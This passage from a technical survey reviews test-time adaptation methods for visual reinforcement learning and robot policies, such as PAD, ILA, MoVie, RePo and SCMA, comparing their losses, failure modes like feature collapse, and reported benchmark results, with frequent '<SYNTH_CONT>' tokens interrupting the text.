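PAD carries its encoder updates forward from step to step. Hansen and colleagues also tried discarding each update after choosing one action, so that every image started from the original weights. Under random colours, the walker scored 406 without adaptation, 441 with updates discarded and 468 with updates kept. Keeping the updates gave the better score in seven of nine tasks, while discarding them did better at turning a hinged object with a finger and reaching for a nearby target. In four of the nine tasks, discarding the updates was worse than not adapting.

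Updates that persist might slowly pull the encoder away from the features the policy head uses. To test this, Hansen and colleagues ran episodes ten times the usual length and found that PAD still improved performance on six of seven tasks. For the walker, PAD's advantage over the fixed policy grew from 15% in a normal episode to 44% (5,505 against 3,830). They suggest that the encoder stays useful because it keeps training on an objective it had already learned alongside the control task. When the environment had not changed, adaptation slightly lowered the average return in all nine DMControl tasks; the walker's fell from 911 to 895.

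Oswald (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in his Duke University master's thesis, *Extending Test-Time Domain Adaptation to Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*. He adapted soft actor-critic policies with self-supervised auxiliary tasks and found a significant risk that the network would overfit to the auxiliary task at the expense of the control task. This overfitting severely degraded control, and the risk was especially high when a policy had to adapt to several environments in succession.

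The two findings are compatible because the long episodes in PAD's tests each stayed in one kind of changed environment, while a policy that moves through several environments carries errors from each into the next. PAD's results therefore support leaving adaptation on for a long run under one change, but not indefinitely across many. *Adaptive Cascading Network for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) describes a similar problem in image recognition, where unconstrained auxiliary updates can interfere with the main task and errors accumulate.

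Tests with camera changes are further evidence that the damage can appear early. In *MoVie*, Yang, Ze and Xu (2023) tried a method close to PAD on scenes with a changed or moving camera, and average DMControl return fell from 493 to 427.

One way to limit overfitting is to restrict how far the policy can change. *Test-time Adapted Reinforcement Learning with Action Entropy Regularization* (2025) trains the policy to be more certain of its actions, an unlabelled objective that differs from PAD's, but its safeguards would also suit PAD. It penalises divergence from the original policy's actions and updates only the layer normalisation weights, a small set of parameters that rescale the network's internal signals. An engineer can also restore the original weights whenever the environment changes. Limiting divergence has a drawback, since a policy that was badly wrong to begin with may need to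 change a lot.

### Adapting a small part of a large model

VLAs have far more weights than PAD's encoder, and recent methods usually freeze nearly all of them. *TTT-VLA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts only a latent prompt, a block of learned numbers that the model receives alongside the image and the written instruction. The auxiliary task is to predict the position of the robot's hand and the state of its gripper, which the robot can measure.

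They tested it on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks for policies trained on real robot data. On the four tasks for the WidowX arm, the average success rate was 51.1% for the ordinary model, 63.5% after joint training with the prompt, and 67.4% after adaptation. As with PAD's video backgrounds, most of the improvement came before deployment. When adaptation helped, it often changed a single decision. In one attempt, the original policy kept pushing down after gripping a carrot, while the adapted policy lifted it.

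Unlike PAD, this method did not work online. Updating the prompt with each new sample greatly reduced success, so Zhang and colleagues first collect a buffer of data and then train on batches of 128. They suspect batch size is the key factor. PAD's batches of 32 cropped images may have partly protected it from a similar drop, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The gain from adaptation has not carried over reliably to another model. *VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to a different VLA, and average WidowX success fell from 64.3% to 63.9%. For one saved version of the model, adapting a single prompt on all four tasks lowered success from 64.1% to 63.3%, but adapting a separate prompt for each task raised it to 66.1%. Apparently the corrections for different tasks can conflict, although Zhang and colleagues had found a negligible difference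 between separate and shared adaptation.

Ji and colleagues propose testing each update before using it. Their auxiliary task is to predict the features of a later image from the current image and the action. The system updates a copy of the prompt while the old prompt still controls the robot, and adopts the copy only if it also predicts the next few observations better than the old prompt does. In one configuration, the success rate was 67.5% without adaptation, 67.3% when the system accepted every update, and 69.0% with the test. Results on a second robot were mixed, and one configuration fell from 72.3% to 71.7%. The test can reject an update that fits only a single moment, but it measures prediction rather than task success, so it would not reliably detect an auxiliary task that is unsuited to the control task, as inverse dynamics was in the maze.

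### Learning from the gap between predicted and actual images

Some VLAs first predict an image of what the robot should see a few steps later and then choose actions based on that prediction. A change in the scene can harm such a model twice, by spoiling the predicted image and by spoiling the actions that depend on it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the prediction as a source of training data. Their method, T³VF, waits until the later image arrives and trains the model to reduce the gap:

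L = (1/B) Σ L_img(ô_{t+n}, o_{t+n})

Here ô_{t+n} is the image predicted at time t, o_{t+n} is the image the camera records n steps later, L_img is the image loss from the model's original training, and B is the number of pairs per update. Park and colleagues set both n and B to 4. Each update changes only the query tokens, a small set of learned inputs that help produce the predicted image.

A large gap does not always mean that the prediction was bad. The model may correctly predict an image of the gripper holding a cup, then choose a poor action and miss. Since the model bases its actions on the predicted image, training it to expect a miss could make its later actions worse. T³VF tries to exclude such cases by looking at how consistent the model's proposed actions are:

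1. Sample five actions for the current step and execute their average, ā.
2. Compute their variance, σ² = (1/5) Σ ‖a_k − ā‖².
3. Compare σ² with the values from the last ten steps. If it falls in the lowest 30%, save the predicted image for training.
4. When the camera records the corresponding later image, add the pair to the batch. After four pairs, update the query tokens and empty the batch.

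If about 30% of steps qualify, the model updates roughly once every 13 steps. The reasoning is that when the five actions agree, the image prediction is the more likely source of the error. But agreement is weak evidence, because a policy can be consistently wrong, as when the CoinRun agent reliably ran past the coin.

The threshold moves with recent values because some parts of a task are harder than others. A fixed cutoff would accept nearly every step in an easy stretch and almost none in a hard one. Park and colleagues compared the options on LIBERO-Plus tasks where the arm starts in a new pose. Success was 29.0% without adaptation, 29.8% using every pair, 28.6% with a fixed cutoff and 31.8% with the moving one. Filtering also saved time. Episodes took about 1.7 times as long as normal when updating at every step, compared with 1.3 times for the full method.

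T³VF was tested on all seven LIBERO-Plus factors with two versions of a model called Mantis. One version had trained on perturbed scenes from LIBERO-Plus, and the other had trained only on standard LIBERO. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Factor | Perturbed training, fixed | Perturbed training, T³VF | Standard training, fixed | Standard training, T³VF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 50.5 | 55.3 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
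| Robot initial state | 29.0 | 31.8 | 15.7 | 16.5 |
| Language | 47.8 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Light | 67.8 | 72.4 | 62.5 | 62.3 |
| Background | 60.3 | 63.0 | 28.9 | 28.7 |
| Sensor noise | 47.4 | 48.2 | 45.9 | 44.8 |
| Object layout | 42.3 | 44.9 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| Average | 49.3 | 52.1 | 39.8 | 40.3 |

The gain of 2.8 points came from the version that had already seen similar changes. For a model that had not seen them, which is the case this kind of adaptation is meant for, the average gain was half a point, and performance fell slightly on three factors. Park and colleagues suggest that the unadapted model could learn less from the new images. They present T³VF as a lightweight aid rather than a dominant solution. Its main advantage is that it needs no rewards, extra networks or separate training run.

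The network that supplies the training target may also make errors in the new scene. In *Juno*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that methods that train a policy to match a frozen predictive model's output assume that the model is still reliable. They therefore correct the predictive model first, using every recorded attempt, because even a failed grasp shows what the action did. They then freeze that model and retrain the policy on successful attempts only. On SimplerEnv, this adaptation raised average success from 68.5% to 72.7%. The second stage requires verifying which attempts succeeded, whereas PAD and T³VF use only unlabelled observations.

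## Matching latent features to those seen in training

PAD keeps training the encoder on an auxiliary task, but its loss doesn't require the encoder to output features that the frozen policy head can use. Several methods add that requirement by using a record of the latent features in the source environment, or of how those features changed from one step to the next. After deployment, they freeze the policy head and retrain the encoder until images from the target environment yield features that fit the record.

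Matching only makes sense if the task and the physics are unchanged. If the physics has changed, matching can spoil an encoder that was working correctly. In the paddle game, action a originally moved the paddle by a, but suppose a worn motor now moves it by only 0.5a. If the encoder outputs cp when the paddle is at position p, a dynamics model from the source environment predicts that the next output will be cp + a, but the actual output is c(p + 0.5a). The squared error, (1 − 0.5c)²a², is smallest at c = 2, so training on it would make the encoder output twice the true position. In such a case the encoder should stay as it is and the dynamics model should change, as in *JEPA-TTT* (2026), which freezes the image encoder and adapts the model that predicts future features.

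Some direct evidence supports freezing the head when only the images have changed. *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) adapts a robot-hand policy to new visual conditions from a limited number of demonstrations, and varies the learning rates of the image encoder and the action decoder (the head) separately. Freezing the action decoder worked best by a strict measure of success, and small updates to the encoder helped while larger ones hurt.

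Distractors seem to disturb the same features that the policy head relies on. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a frozen encoder and identifies the directions in which its features vary most when only task-relevant things change. When the state was held fixed and only irrelevant visual details changed, the features shifted mainly along those same directions, so an engineer couldn't fix the problem by discarding a few unimportant directions.

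### Invariance through Latent Alignment

Invariance through Latent Alignment (ILA), a 2021 method by Yoneda and colleagues, works with any pretrained policy that has an encoder and a head, whereas PAD needs a policy trained with the auxiliary task from the start. However, ILA needs access to the source environment before deployment to collect features for comparison.

1. In the source environment, take random actions and store the encoder's feature vectors z together with the actions a.
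2. Train two small networks on the stored data. C_fwd predicts the next feature vector from the current one and the action, and C_inv is an inverse dynamics model like PAD's.
3. In the target environment, take random actions again and store the images and actions.
4. Train a discriminator D, a network that gives each feature vector a score, to score source features high and target features low.
5. Update the encoder so that target features score higher and the two dynamics networks, now frozen, make smaller errors on them.
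6. Alternate between steps 4 and 5, with five discriminator updates for each encoder update. Then run the original policy head on the adapted encoder's features.

The encoder minimises the sum of two losses. The adversarial loss, which the discriminator maximises, is

J_adv = E[D(z_source)] + E[1 − D(π_e(o_target))]

where E denotes an average over the stored data. The dynamics loss for a pair of successive target images is

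L_dyn = ‖C_fwd(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖² + ‖C_inv(z_t, z_{t+1}) − a_t‖²

The discriminator compares feature vectors of 100 numbers, so ILA never has to generate a clean image. Without matched pairs of source and target images, though, the adversarial loss can't always identify the right encoder. Suppose the paddle's position p is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. An encoder that outputs −p produces the same distribution of features as one that outputs p, so both get the same adversarial loss, although the mirrored encoder would make the policy move the paddle the wrong way. The dynamics loss penalizes the mirrored encoder. If action a moves the paddle by a, the mirrored feature changes by −a, so an inverse model learned in the source environment predicts −a, and the squared error is 4a².

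In practice, the dynamics loss contributed almost nothing. Yoneda and colleagues removed each loss in turn, using policies trained with DrQ-v2, a reinforcement learning algorithm that randomly shifts its training images to make the policy more robust. The table shows average returns over nine DMControl tasks with the distractions at full strength.

| Distraction | No adaptation | Full ILA | Without dynamics loss | Without adversarial loss |
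|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 228 | 602 | 615 | 176 |
| Colours | 234 | 536 | 534 | 117 |
| Camera pose | 345 | 417 | 407 | 208 |

The same policies averaged about 960 in clean scenes, so ILA recovered roughly half of the drop caused by the backgrounds and about an eighth of the drop caused by the camera changes. Yoneda and colleagues suggest that distractions may not change the pattern of transitions between features, in which case the dynamics loss would have little to correct. The pretrained encoder probably also starts much closer to the right solution than to a mirrored one.

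Adapting with the dynamics loss alone was worse than not adapting. The dynamics networks had trained only on source features, so their predictions may be meaningless for target features that look very different. In his doctoral thesis, *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics*, Yoneda (2024) proposes that this loss helps only when the source and target features are already reasonably close.

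ILA also helped policies that were already fairly robust. With changed backgrounds, it raised the average return of SVEA, another algorithm that trains on altered images, from 450 to 732. Across three algorithms and nine tasks, return rose in 26 of 27 cases. However, Yoneda and colleagues modified the Distracting Control Suite to keep the same distraction for each run, instead of changing it every episode as the original does. Their results therefore apply to a robot that moves to one new scene and stays there.

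Yoneda and colleagues compared ILA with PAD on soft actor-critic policies trained with inverse dynamics as an extra task. The policies averaged 835 in clean scenes. With new backgrounds, they averaged 213 without adaptation, 279 with PAD and 425 with ILA. The corresponding averages were 230, 271 and 402 with new colours, and 319, 326 and 412 with new camera poses. Yoneda and colleagues suspect that PAD performed poorly because its loss does not push target features towards the source distribution.

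ILA was also tested on a real robot arm that had to move its gripper to a red disc on a table. The policy had trained in simulation and received only a camera image. Without adaptation, it kept moving the gripper to the edge of the table wherever the disc was, and succeeded in 15% of 20 episodes. After ILA, it succeeded in about 90%. Random actions suit this task unusually well because they can carry the gripper over much of the table.

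More updates did not always improve performance. Without rewards, an engineer can't tell when the return starts to fall and the updates should stop. One option is to test the adaptation in a simulator with an artificial distraction, where rewards are available, and reuse the number of updates that worked best, though the best number may be different for the real shift.

### A frozen dynamics model as supervisor

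Yang and colleagues designed MoVie, their 2023 method, for cameras that have moved. It applies to policies that already contain a latent dynamics model d, which predicts the next features from the current features and an action. Such a policy uses d to compare possible actions before choosing one. Since d was trained on source features, it can stand in for ILA's stored data. MoVie freezes d and trains the encoder to minimise

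L = ‖d(π_e(o_t), a_t) − π_e(o_{t+1})‖

The formula is the same one used to train the dynamics model, but now only the encoder can change, so it reduces the error by outputting features that behave as they did in the source environment.

A new camera position moves and distorts everything in the image, which is hard to undo by adjusting an encoder's existing weights. MoVie therefore adds two spatial transformers, one before the encoder's first convolutional layer and one after it. Each contains a small network that outputs six numbers, φ₁₁ to φ₂₃. To fill position (x, y) of its output, the transformer copies the value at position (x′, y′) of its input, where

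x′ = φ₁₁x + φ₁₂y + φ₁₃
y′ = φ₂₁x + φ₂₂y + φ₂₃

These equations can shift, rotate, stretch or shear an image. For example, if φ₁₁ = φ₂₂ = 1, φ₁₃ = 0.1 and the rest are zero, the whole image moves sideways by 0.1. The transformer at the input handles each video frame separately, so it can change its correction as the camera moves. It cannot reproduce some effects of a new viewpoint, such as nearby objects shifting more than distant ones.

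The system stores up to 256 recent transitions. After every step in the environment, it makes 32 updates, each on a random batch of 32 transitions. The learning rate is 10⁻⁵ for the transformers and, on most tasks, 10⁻⁷ for the rest of the encoder, so the original weights barely change. Yang and colleagues report that adaptation usually settles within a few episodes, sometimes within one.

They tested it in simulation on 11 DMControl tasks, four tasks with an xArm robot arm and three with Adroit, a five-fingered hand. The camera either sat in a new fixed position, moved steadily, shook at random or had a wider field of view. The figures in the table are averages over these four conditions, except in the column for the original camera.

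| Tasks | Original camera | No adaptation | Dynamics loss, no transformers | Inverse dynamics with transformers | MoVie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl (return) | 852 | 493 | 521 | 427 | 656 |
| xArm (success) | 87% | 28% | 40% | 32% | 52% |
| Adroit (success) | 74% | 21% | 30% | 21% | 53% |

The version with inverse dynamics, which closely resembles PAD, had the same transformers as MoVie, so its lower scores suggest that its loss was the weaker part. But the transformers mattered too, since MoVie's dynamics loss added only 28 points on DMControl without them, compared with 163 for the full method.

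Results differed greatly between conditions, which the averages don't show. xArm success rose from 34% to 75% with a wider field of view, but only from 42% to 45% with a shaking camera. With the camera in a new position, the walker's return when running fell from 127 to 94, while Adroit's success at opening a door rose from 0% to 66%. Yang and colleagues used three random seeds and did no tests on a real robot.

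MoVie's success with a dynamics loss seems to conflict with ILA's ablation, where the same kind of loss, used alone, made policies worse. Several differences between the set-ups could explain this. MoVie trained its dynamics model together with the encoder, whereas ILA trained its dynamics networks afterwards on data from random actions. MoVie's encoder learning rate on DMControl was also a thousandth of the rate ILA used for DrQ-v2, so inaccurate gradients could do less damage. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

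### Can the features collapse?

An encoder trained to make its next features predictable may output the same vector for every image, a failure called feature collapse. Inverse dynamics avoids this risk. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) describes feature collapse as a known risk when an encoder and a dynamics model train together.

Freezing the dynamics model d removes the easiest way for the encoder to collapse to a constant output z₀. *SJEPA* (2026) proves that a constant encoder has zero prediction error whenever z₀ is a fixed point of d, meaning that d predicts z₀ will not change. A dynamics model that is still training can learn to make z₀ a fixed point. If the model is frozen, collapse has zero error only if d(z₀, a) = z₀ already holds for every action a in the data.

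In the paddle game, the frozen model for the paddle's position is d(p, a) = p + a. A constant encoder has a squared error of a², which penalises collapse whenever the paddle moves. If the game also has a target that stays at position g throughout each episode, the correct dynamics model predicts that g will not change, so every value of g is a fixed point. An encoder that outputs 0.3 as the target's position in every episode therefore has no prediction error, even though the policy needs the target's true position.

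With the model frozen, complete collapse therefore raises the loss in most control tasks, but the encoder can still drop features that do not move. Other errors also go uncorrected. A constant offset in the paddle's position does not affect the loss, as with inverse dynamics, and neither does swapping a good fruit with a rotten one if both fall at the same speed.

A theoretical result in *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) points to the same weakness. The paper studies encoders and dynamics models that train together, with an added term that preserves information and so discourages collapse. It shows that the encoder can still mix the true variables together even when prediction is accurate. The paper's guarantee that the encoder separates d variables requires 2d + 1 actions that affect those variables in sufficiently different ways. Falling fruit does not meet this condition,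 because no action changes how it falls.

To test the practical effect of freezing the dynamics model, Yang and colleagues let it train alongside the encoder on five tasks. The table shows results for three of these tasks, averaged over the four camera conditions.

| Task | No adaptation | Both train | Dynamics model frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a ball in a cup | 876 | 553 | 960 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 385 | 211 | 747 |
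| Running (cheetah) | 209 | 411 | 434 |

On two of these tasks, training both parts was worse than leaving the policy unchanged. Collapse or another kind of drift could have caused this, but the paper does not report whether the features became constant. The cheetah gained nearly as much with both parts training, so training both does not always cause collapse.

Some evidence also suggests that still features survive in practice. In DMControl's reacher tasks, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target that stays in place for the whole episode. With the camera in a new position, MoVie raised the return on the harder version from 593 to 821, which would be unlikely if the encoder had lost the target. The encoder starts from weights that already locate the target, and the low learning rate keeps it close to them. An engineer can check whether still features survive by comparing how much each feature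 varies across episodes before and after adaptation. The check needs data from several episodes because the target doesn't move within one.

Recent methods differ in which parts they freeze. *AdaJEPA* (2026) adapts a world model for planning and reports gains under blur, noise and changed lighting. According to *Sandwich-Residuals* (2026), *AdaJEPA* updates one block of the predictor and the last part of the encoder, so it lacks the safeguard of a fully frozen dynamics model. However, a decoder trained on the original features could still reconstruct the scene after adaptation, which is evidence against collapse. *Sandwich-Residuals* freezes the encoder and the predictor, and trains only small correction modules before and after the predictor. The frozen encoder cannot collapse, but the method cannot recover information that the encoder fails to extract from the new images.

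Even without collapse, better predictions may not produce better actions. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) argues for adapting a world model with the planning goal in mind. Its experiments compare this approach with AdaJEPA's prediction loss, using the same data and planner and adapting the same parameters, so any difference comes from the loss.

### When the two data sets visit different states

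Matching distributions can also go wrong when the robot has been in different places in the two environments. Suppose the paddle was equally often at every position from 0 to 6 in the source environment, but has only been between 0 and 3 in the target environment. Although the encoder is already correct, the discriminator can still separate the two data sets because no target feature lies above 3. The encoder can remove this difference by doubling its output, so that a paddle at 3 appears to be at 6. The distributions then match perfectly, but the policy acts on the wrong positions.

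This is likely to happen when the policy collects its own data. A walker whose policy fails on a new background falls over, so its images show a body on the ground, while most of the stored source features come from a walking body. ILA avoids the problem by taking random actions in both environments. If the physics and starting positions are the same, random actions lead to the same states equally often in both.

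A walker taking random actions rarely walks. Yoneda and colleagues acknowledge that only a competent policy can reach some states, and they were surprised that random data worked so well. Perhaps a new background shifts the features in much the same way for every pose, so a correction learned from random movements also works for walking. A camera change would be less likely to shift the features so uniformly, because it affects objects differently depending on where they are.

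Matching features to those seen in training can remove information the policy needs, because it treats every new combination of features as an error. When the coin in CoinRun is moved away from the wall, a correct encoder should output a combination of features that never occurred in training. A discriminator would flag that combination as unlike the training data, and the encoder could learn to avoid the flag by no longer representing that the coin and the wall are apart.

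### Matching the range instead of the distribution

Zhu, Simchowitz and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, relaxed the requirement that the distributions be equal. RePo trains a world model that predicts rewards and future latent states while keeping as little other information from the images as possible. After deployment, it adapts only the image encoder and freezes the rest of the model and the policy. Target features have to lie within the range of the source features, but need not occur equally often. The encoder minimises

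D(τ · P_source ‖ P_target), with τ ≥ 0 and E_source[τ] = 1

Here P_source and P_target are the distributions of encoder outputs, D measures how far apart two distributions are, and τ is a learned function that gives each source feature a weight. In the paddle example, τ can be 2 for positions from 0 to 3 and 0 for positions above 3. The weighted source distribution then equals the target distribution, so matching them does not push the encoder to stretch its outputs.

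The same freedom makes collapse easier, because τ can put nearly all its weight on a single point and the encoder can then map every image there. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues train the encoder to give the same features to both images in a calibration pair, which shows the same state in the two environments. In their two-dimensional example, the target data cover half the source range. A penalty that preserved the distances between successive states recovered the right shape but not its position, and a few well-spread calibration pairs corrected the position.

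RePo therefore needs more from the target environment than ILA or MoVie, although it needs no rewards there. In the experiments, an expert policy collected 10 calibration trajectories, and the adapting policy collected further unpaired images as it ran. In a simulator, an engineer can create pairs by rendering the same states with two backgrounds. On a real robot, someone would have to reproduce the same states in both environments, which may be impractical for moving objects and impossible if the source environment no longer exists.

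Zhu and colleagues tested the method on three DMControl tasks, in which a walker had to stand, a walker had to walk and a cheetah had to run. They trained the policies with static backgrounds and then switched to video backgrounds. Return came close to its original level within 50,000 steps in the target environment. It was lower when the method matched full distributions, and lower still without the calibration pairs, when the features tended to collapse. Using the pairs alone was not enough. Results also worsened when the pairs were collected with random actions instead of by the expert, so the calibration data need to include states that matter for the task.

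### Using actions to find matching images

If exact pairs are unavailable, actions can help identify images that should have similar features. *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (2025) points out that matching the distribution of features alone can miss detailed correspondences. It trains a policy on simulated and real demonstrations together, and aligns features jointly with their accompanying actions. A simulated image of a closing gripper then tends to match a real image of a closing gripper rather than an opening one. To allow for a real data set much smaller than the simulated one, the method does not force the two distributions to match fully.

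*RARA* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to large pretrained robot policies. For a new task such as opening a blender lid, the method searches the original training data for demonstrations with similar written instructions, such as removing a pot lid. It then pairs each new image with old images that precede a similar sequence of actions, allowing for differences in speed. Training brings the features of paired images closer together and moves those of images with different actions further apart. Another loss keeps the features of the old images close to their original values so that the policy does not forget how to represent them. Finally, the policy trains on the new demonstrations with this loss still active.

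On 13 tasks in simulation and on a real robot, this raised average success over ordinary fine-tuning by 9.5 percentage points in the conditions that the demonstrations covered, and by 13.6 points with new cameras, backgrounds, objects or layouts. Kang and colleagues used 50 to 100 demonstrations per task in simulation and 50 to 80 on the real robot, which is far more supervision than ILA or MoVie needs. The final stage can change the policy head as well as the encoder.

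## Restoring a clean image with a world model

PAD, ILA and MoVie all change the encoder, so if a robot uses several policies, each one needs its own adaptation. Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation (SCMA; Zhou et al., 2025) changes the image instead. A denoiser network turns each cluttered image from the target environment into a clean one, and the original policy acts on the result. The policy's weights stay the same, but the policy can no longer respond to anything the denoiser has removed.

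A denoiser is straightforward to train on pairs of images showing the same scene with and without clutter. A deployed robot rarely has such pairs, so SCMA uses a world model instead. The procedure has four steps.

1. In the source environment, train the policy and a world model, then freeze both.
2. In the target environment, run the policy on the denoiser's output. Record the cluttered images, the actions and, if available, the rewards.
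3. Pass the recorded images through the denoiser and compute the losses described below.
4. Update the denoiser to reduce the sum of the losses, then return to step 2.

### The three losses

Let oⁿ be a cluttered image and m the denoiser, so that m(oⁿ) is the restored image. The first loss measures agreement with the world model. The world model compresses the restored images and the actions into latent features, then redraws each image from those features. If ô is the redrawn image, the loss in its simplest form is

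L_sc = ‖m(oⁿ) − ô‖²

The world model has learned only clean scenes, so it can reconstruct a walker but not the video behind it. Any video left in the restored image therefore tends to raise the loss.

Removing this loss hurt more than removing either of the others when Zhou and colleagues tested each in turn on full video backgrounds (video_hard). Without it, very little pushes the denoiser towards clean images. It could return the cluttered image unchanged and still do perfectly on the second loss, which measures whether the cluttered image is recoverable. For that, another network, n, tries to recreate the cluttered image from the restored one:

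L_n = ‖n(m(oⁿ)) − oⁿ‖²

Without the recoverability loss, the denoiser can score well under the world model by producing a typical clean image regardless of the camera input. For example, an image of an upright walker would score well even if the real walker had fallen over.

The third loss, L_rew, compares the reward the robot received with the reward the world model predicts from the restored images. If the ball is missing from a restored image, the world model predicts less accurately whether the robot will earn the reward for catching it. Removing this loss lowered returns considerably, especially when the task depended on a small object.

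In theory there should be a fourth term, which penalises latent features that differ from what the world model predicts from the previous features and action. Zhou and colleagues left it out because it made the restored images worse. Omitting it probably weakens the check on motion, since each image in a sequence can look clean even when the motion between images doesn't match the actions.

### Restricting the denoiser to a mask

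By default the denoiser can change an image in any way. When the background is the only problem, an engineer can restrict it to a mask, which multiplies every pixel by a weight between 0 and 1:

restored image = w × oⁿ

The mask can have a separate weight for each colour channel. If a pixel of the video has red, green and blue values of (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), weights of (0.5, 0.5, 1) turn it into (0.3, 0.2, 0.2), and weights of zero turn it black. Weights near zero stop the policy from using that pixel. But a mask can only darken pixels, so it can't move the walker back to its usual place after the camera shifts or fill in a hidden leg.

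A mask could also block too much. *TaskSense* (2026), which filters the images entering a world model, guards against this by also training the filter on inverse dynamics, because a filter that hid the robot's arm would make the robot's actions hard to predict.

Masks can be combined with ordinary image repair. In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a system called ACO-MoE to repair an image's colours, keep the robot and the task objects, and replace everything else with a constant colour. Average return on video_hard fell by 57% when they left out the loss that trains the mask, and by 11% when they left out the loss for repairing colours. But their policies had trained on images with the background already removed, so a missing mask was bound to lower their return.

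### Several translations can fit the same data

Zhou and colleagues call two ways of cluttering a scene homogeneous if both turn the clean images into the same distribution of cluttered images. They prove that the best solutions to the matching problem are exactly the denoisers that undo one of these homogeneous ways of cluttering. The correct denoiser is always among them, but the method cannot identify it without rewards or paired images.

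This can reverse a decision in the paddle game. Suppose good fruit is red and rotten fruit is green in the source environment. They fall equally often and at the same speed, and the policy catches red fruit and avoids green. In the target environment, good fruit is teal and rotten fruit is orange. Two translations fit the images equally well.

| Fruit in the target environment | Translation A | Translation B | Reward for catching it | Predicted reward under A | Predicted reward under B |
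|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (teal) | Red | Green | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Rotten (orange) | Green | Red | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Both translations produce red fruit half the time and green fruit half the time, and both let a second network recover the original colours. The policy plays as well as before with A, but with B it catches all the rotten fruit and avoids all the good fruit.

Rewards resolve the ambiguity between A and B. Each time the policy catches an orange fruit under B, the world model predicts +1 but the robot receives −1, a squared error of (1 − (−1))² = 4. Under A the error is zero. For this to work, the policy has to catch some fruit, because a paddle that never touches any receives the same reward under both translations.

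Unequal frequencies would also help. If 70% of the fruit were good in both environments, only A would produce red fruit 70% of the time. Zhou and colleagues group the clean images that are equally likely, then multiply the factorials of the group sizes to count the homogeneous ways of cluttering. Two equally likely images give 2! = 2 possibilities, and ten give 10! = 3,628,800. Conditioning on the robot's actions can rule out some of these possibilities, such as a translation that mirrors the paddle, but not a swap of the fruit's colours.

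Training a real network doesn't search every possible shuffle of its images. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019) argues that networks trained this way tend to learn translations that change the input as little as possible, and points out that a translation can fail to preserve meaning even if the original image can be recovered from it. A preference for small changes often helps, but here it would favour B, because teal is closer to green and orange is closer to red. A mask would make things worse, because it can turn orange into red by removing green light but can't turn teal into red. Restricting the denoiser therefore helps only if the restriction suits the actual change.

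If rewards are unavailable, a few paired images may be enough. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) studies the same ambiguity in collections of still images. In its experiments, existing methods trained to translate handwritten digits into rotated ones could turn a 7 into a different digit. The paper proves that a single matched pair identifies the right translation if, roughly speaking, each part of the original image affects only a limited part of the translated one. In practice, up to ten pairs usually gave sensible results for 128-by-128-pixel images. In the paddle game, one teal fruit known to be good would rule out B. Nobody has shown that so few pairs would be enough for SCMA, whose images also depend on the policy's own actions.

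### What happens without rewards

Zhou and colleagues measured how much SCMA depends on rewards by running it with and without L_rew. The table gives average returns on video_hard over three random seeds per task.

| Task | With rewards | Without rewards | Share of return kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a ball in a cup | 809 | 215 | 27% |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 773 | 145 | 19% |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 948 | 769 | 81% |
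| Walker standing | 953 | 328 | 34% |
| Walker walking | 722 | 129 | 18% |
| Average | 841 | 317 | 38% |

The averages are (809 + 773 + 948 + 953 + 722) / 5 = 841 and (215 + 145 + 769 + 328 + 129) / 5 = 317.2. An engineer who reads only the headline result of 841 would greatly overestimate how well SCMA works on a robot that receives no rewards.

Zhou and colleagues find that rewards make the denoiser focus on tiny but critical features, such as the ball and the pole. The image losses add up errors over all the pixels, so a small object contributes very little. If the ball covers nine of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 image, and the denoiser erases it, leaving an error of 0.5 in each of those pixels, the squared error is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25. An error of just 0.03 in each of the other 4,087 pixels adds up to about 3.7. Making the background slightly more accurate can therefore reduce the loss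 more than restoring the ball. But the reward depends entirely on whether the ball is in the cup, so the reward loss penalises the missing ball directly.

The ball may also be missing from the world model. *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation* (2024) reports that world models predict the position of a target poorly when it is less than five pixels across, and that giving the target much more weight in the image loss lets the agent learn the task. According to *HarmonyDream* (2023), image prediction can dominate the training of a world model, and giving more weight to reward prediction helps the model capture details such as whether a robot has lifted a lever. SCMA freezes its world model, so it can't correct such an omission after deployment. Before relying on SCMA, an engineer can pass clean images through the world model and check that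 the redrawn images show every object the task depends on.

Size doesn't explain all the losses. The walker fills much more of the image than the ball, yet its return for walking fell by 82%. Perhaps the walker falls when its images are poorly restored, so the denoiser rarely trains on images of walking. The ambiguity in the theorem could also contribute, for example if the denoiser draws a plausible walker in the wrong pose. The published results don't separate these explanations.

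The tasks that suffer also depend on what has changed:

| Change | With rewards (average return) | Without rewards (average return) |
|---|---|---|
| Video background | 841 | 317 |
| Moving camera | 861 | 451 |
| Random colours | 906 | 646 |
| A quarter of the image hidden | 895 | 312 |

Finger spinning, which did best without rewards on video backgrounds, fell from 952 to 46 when the camera moved. With random colours, ball-in-cup scored higher without rewards (881) than with them (817). The backgrounds in that test are less cluttered than a video, so the ball may have been easier to preserve. Averaged over all four changes, SCMA scored 876 with rewards and 432 without, barely above the 413 that Zhou and colleagues measured for PAD.

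### Hidden parts of the image

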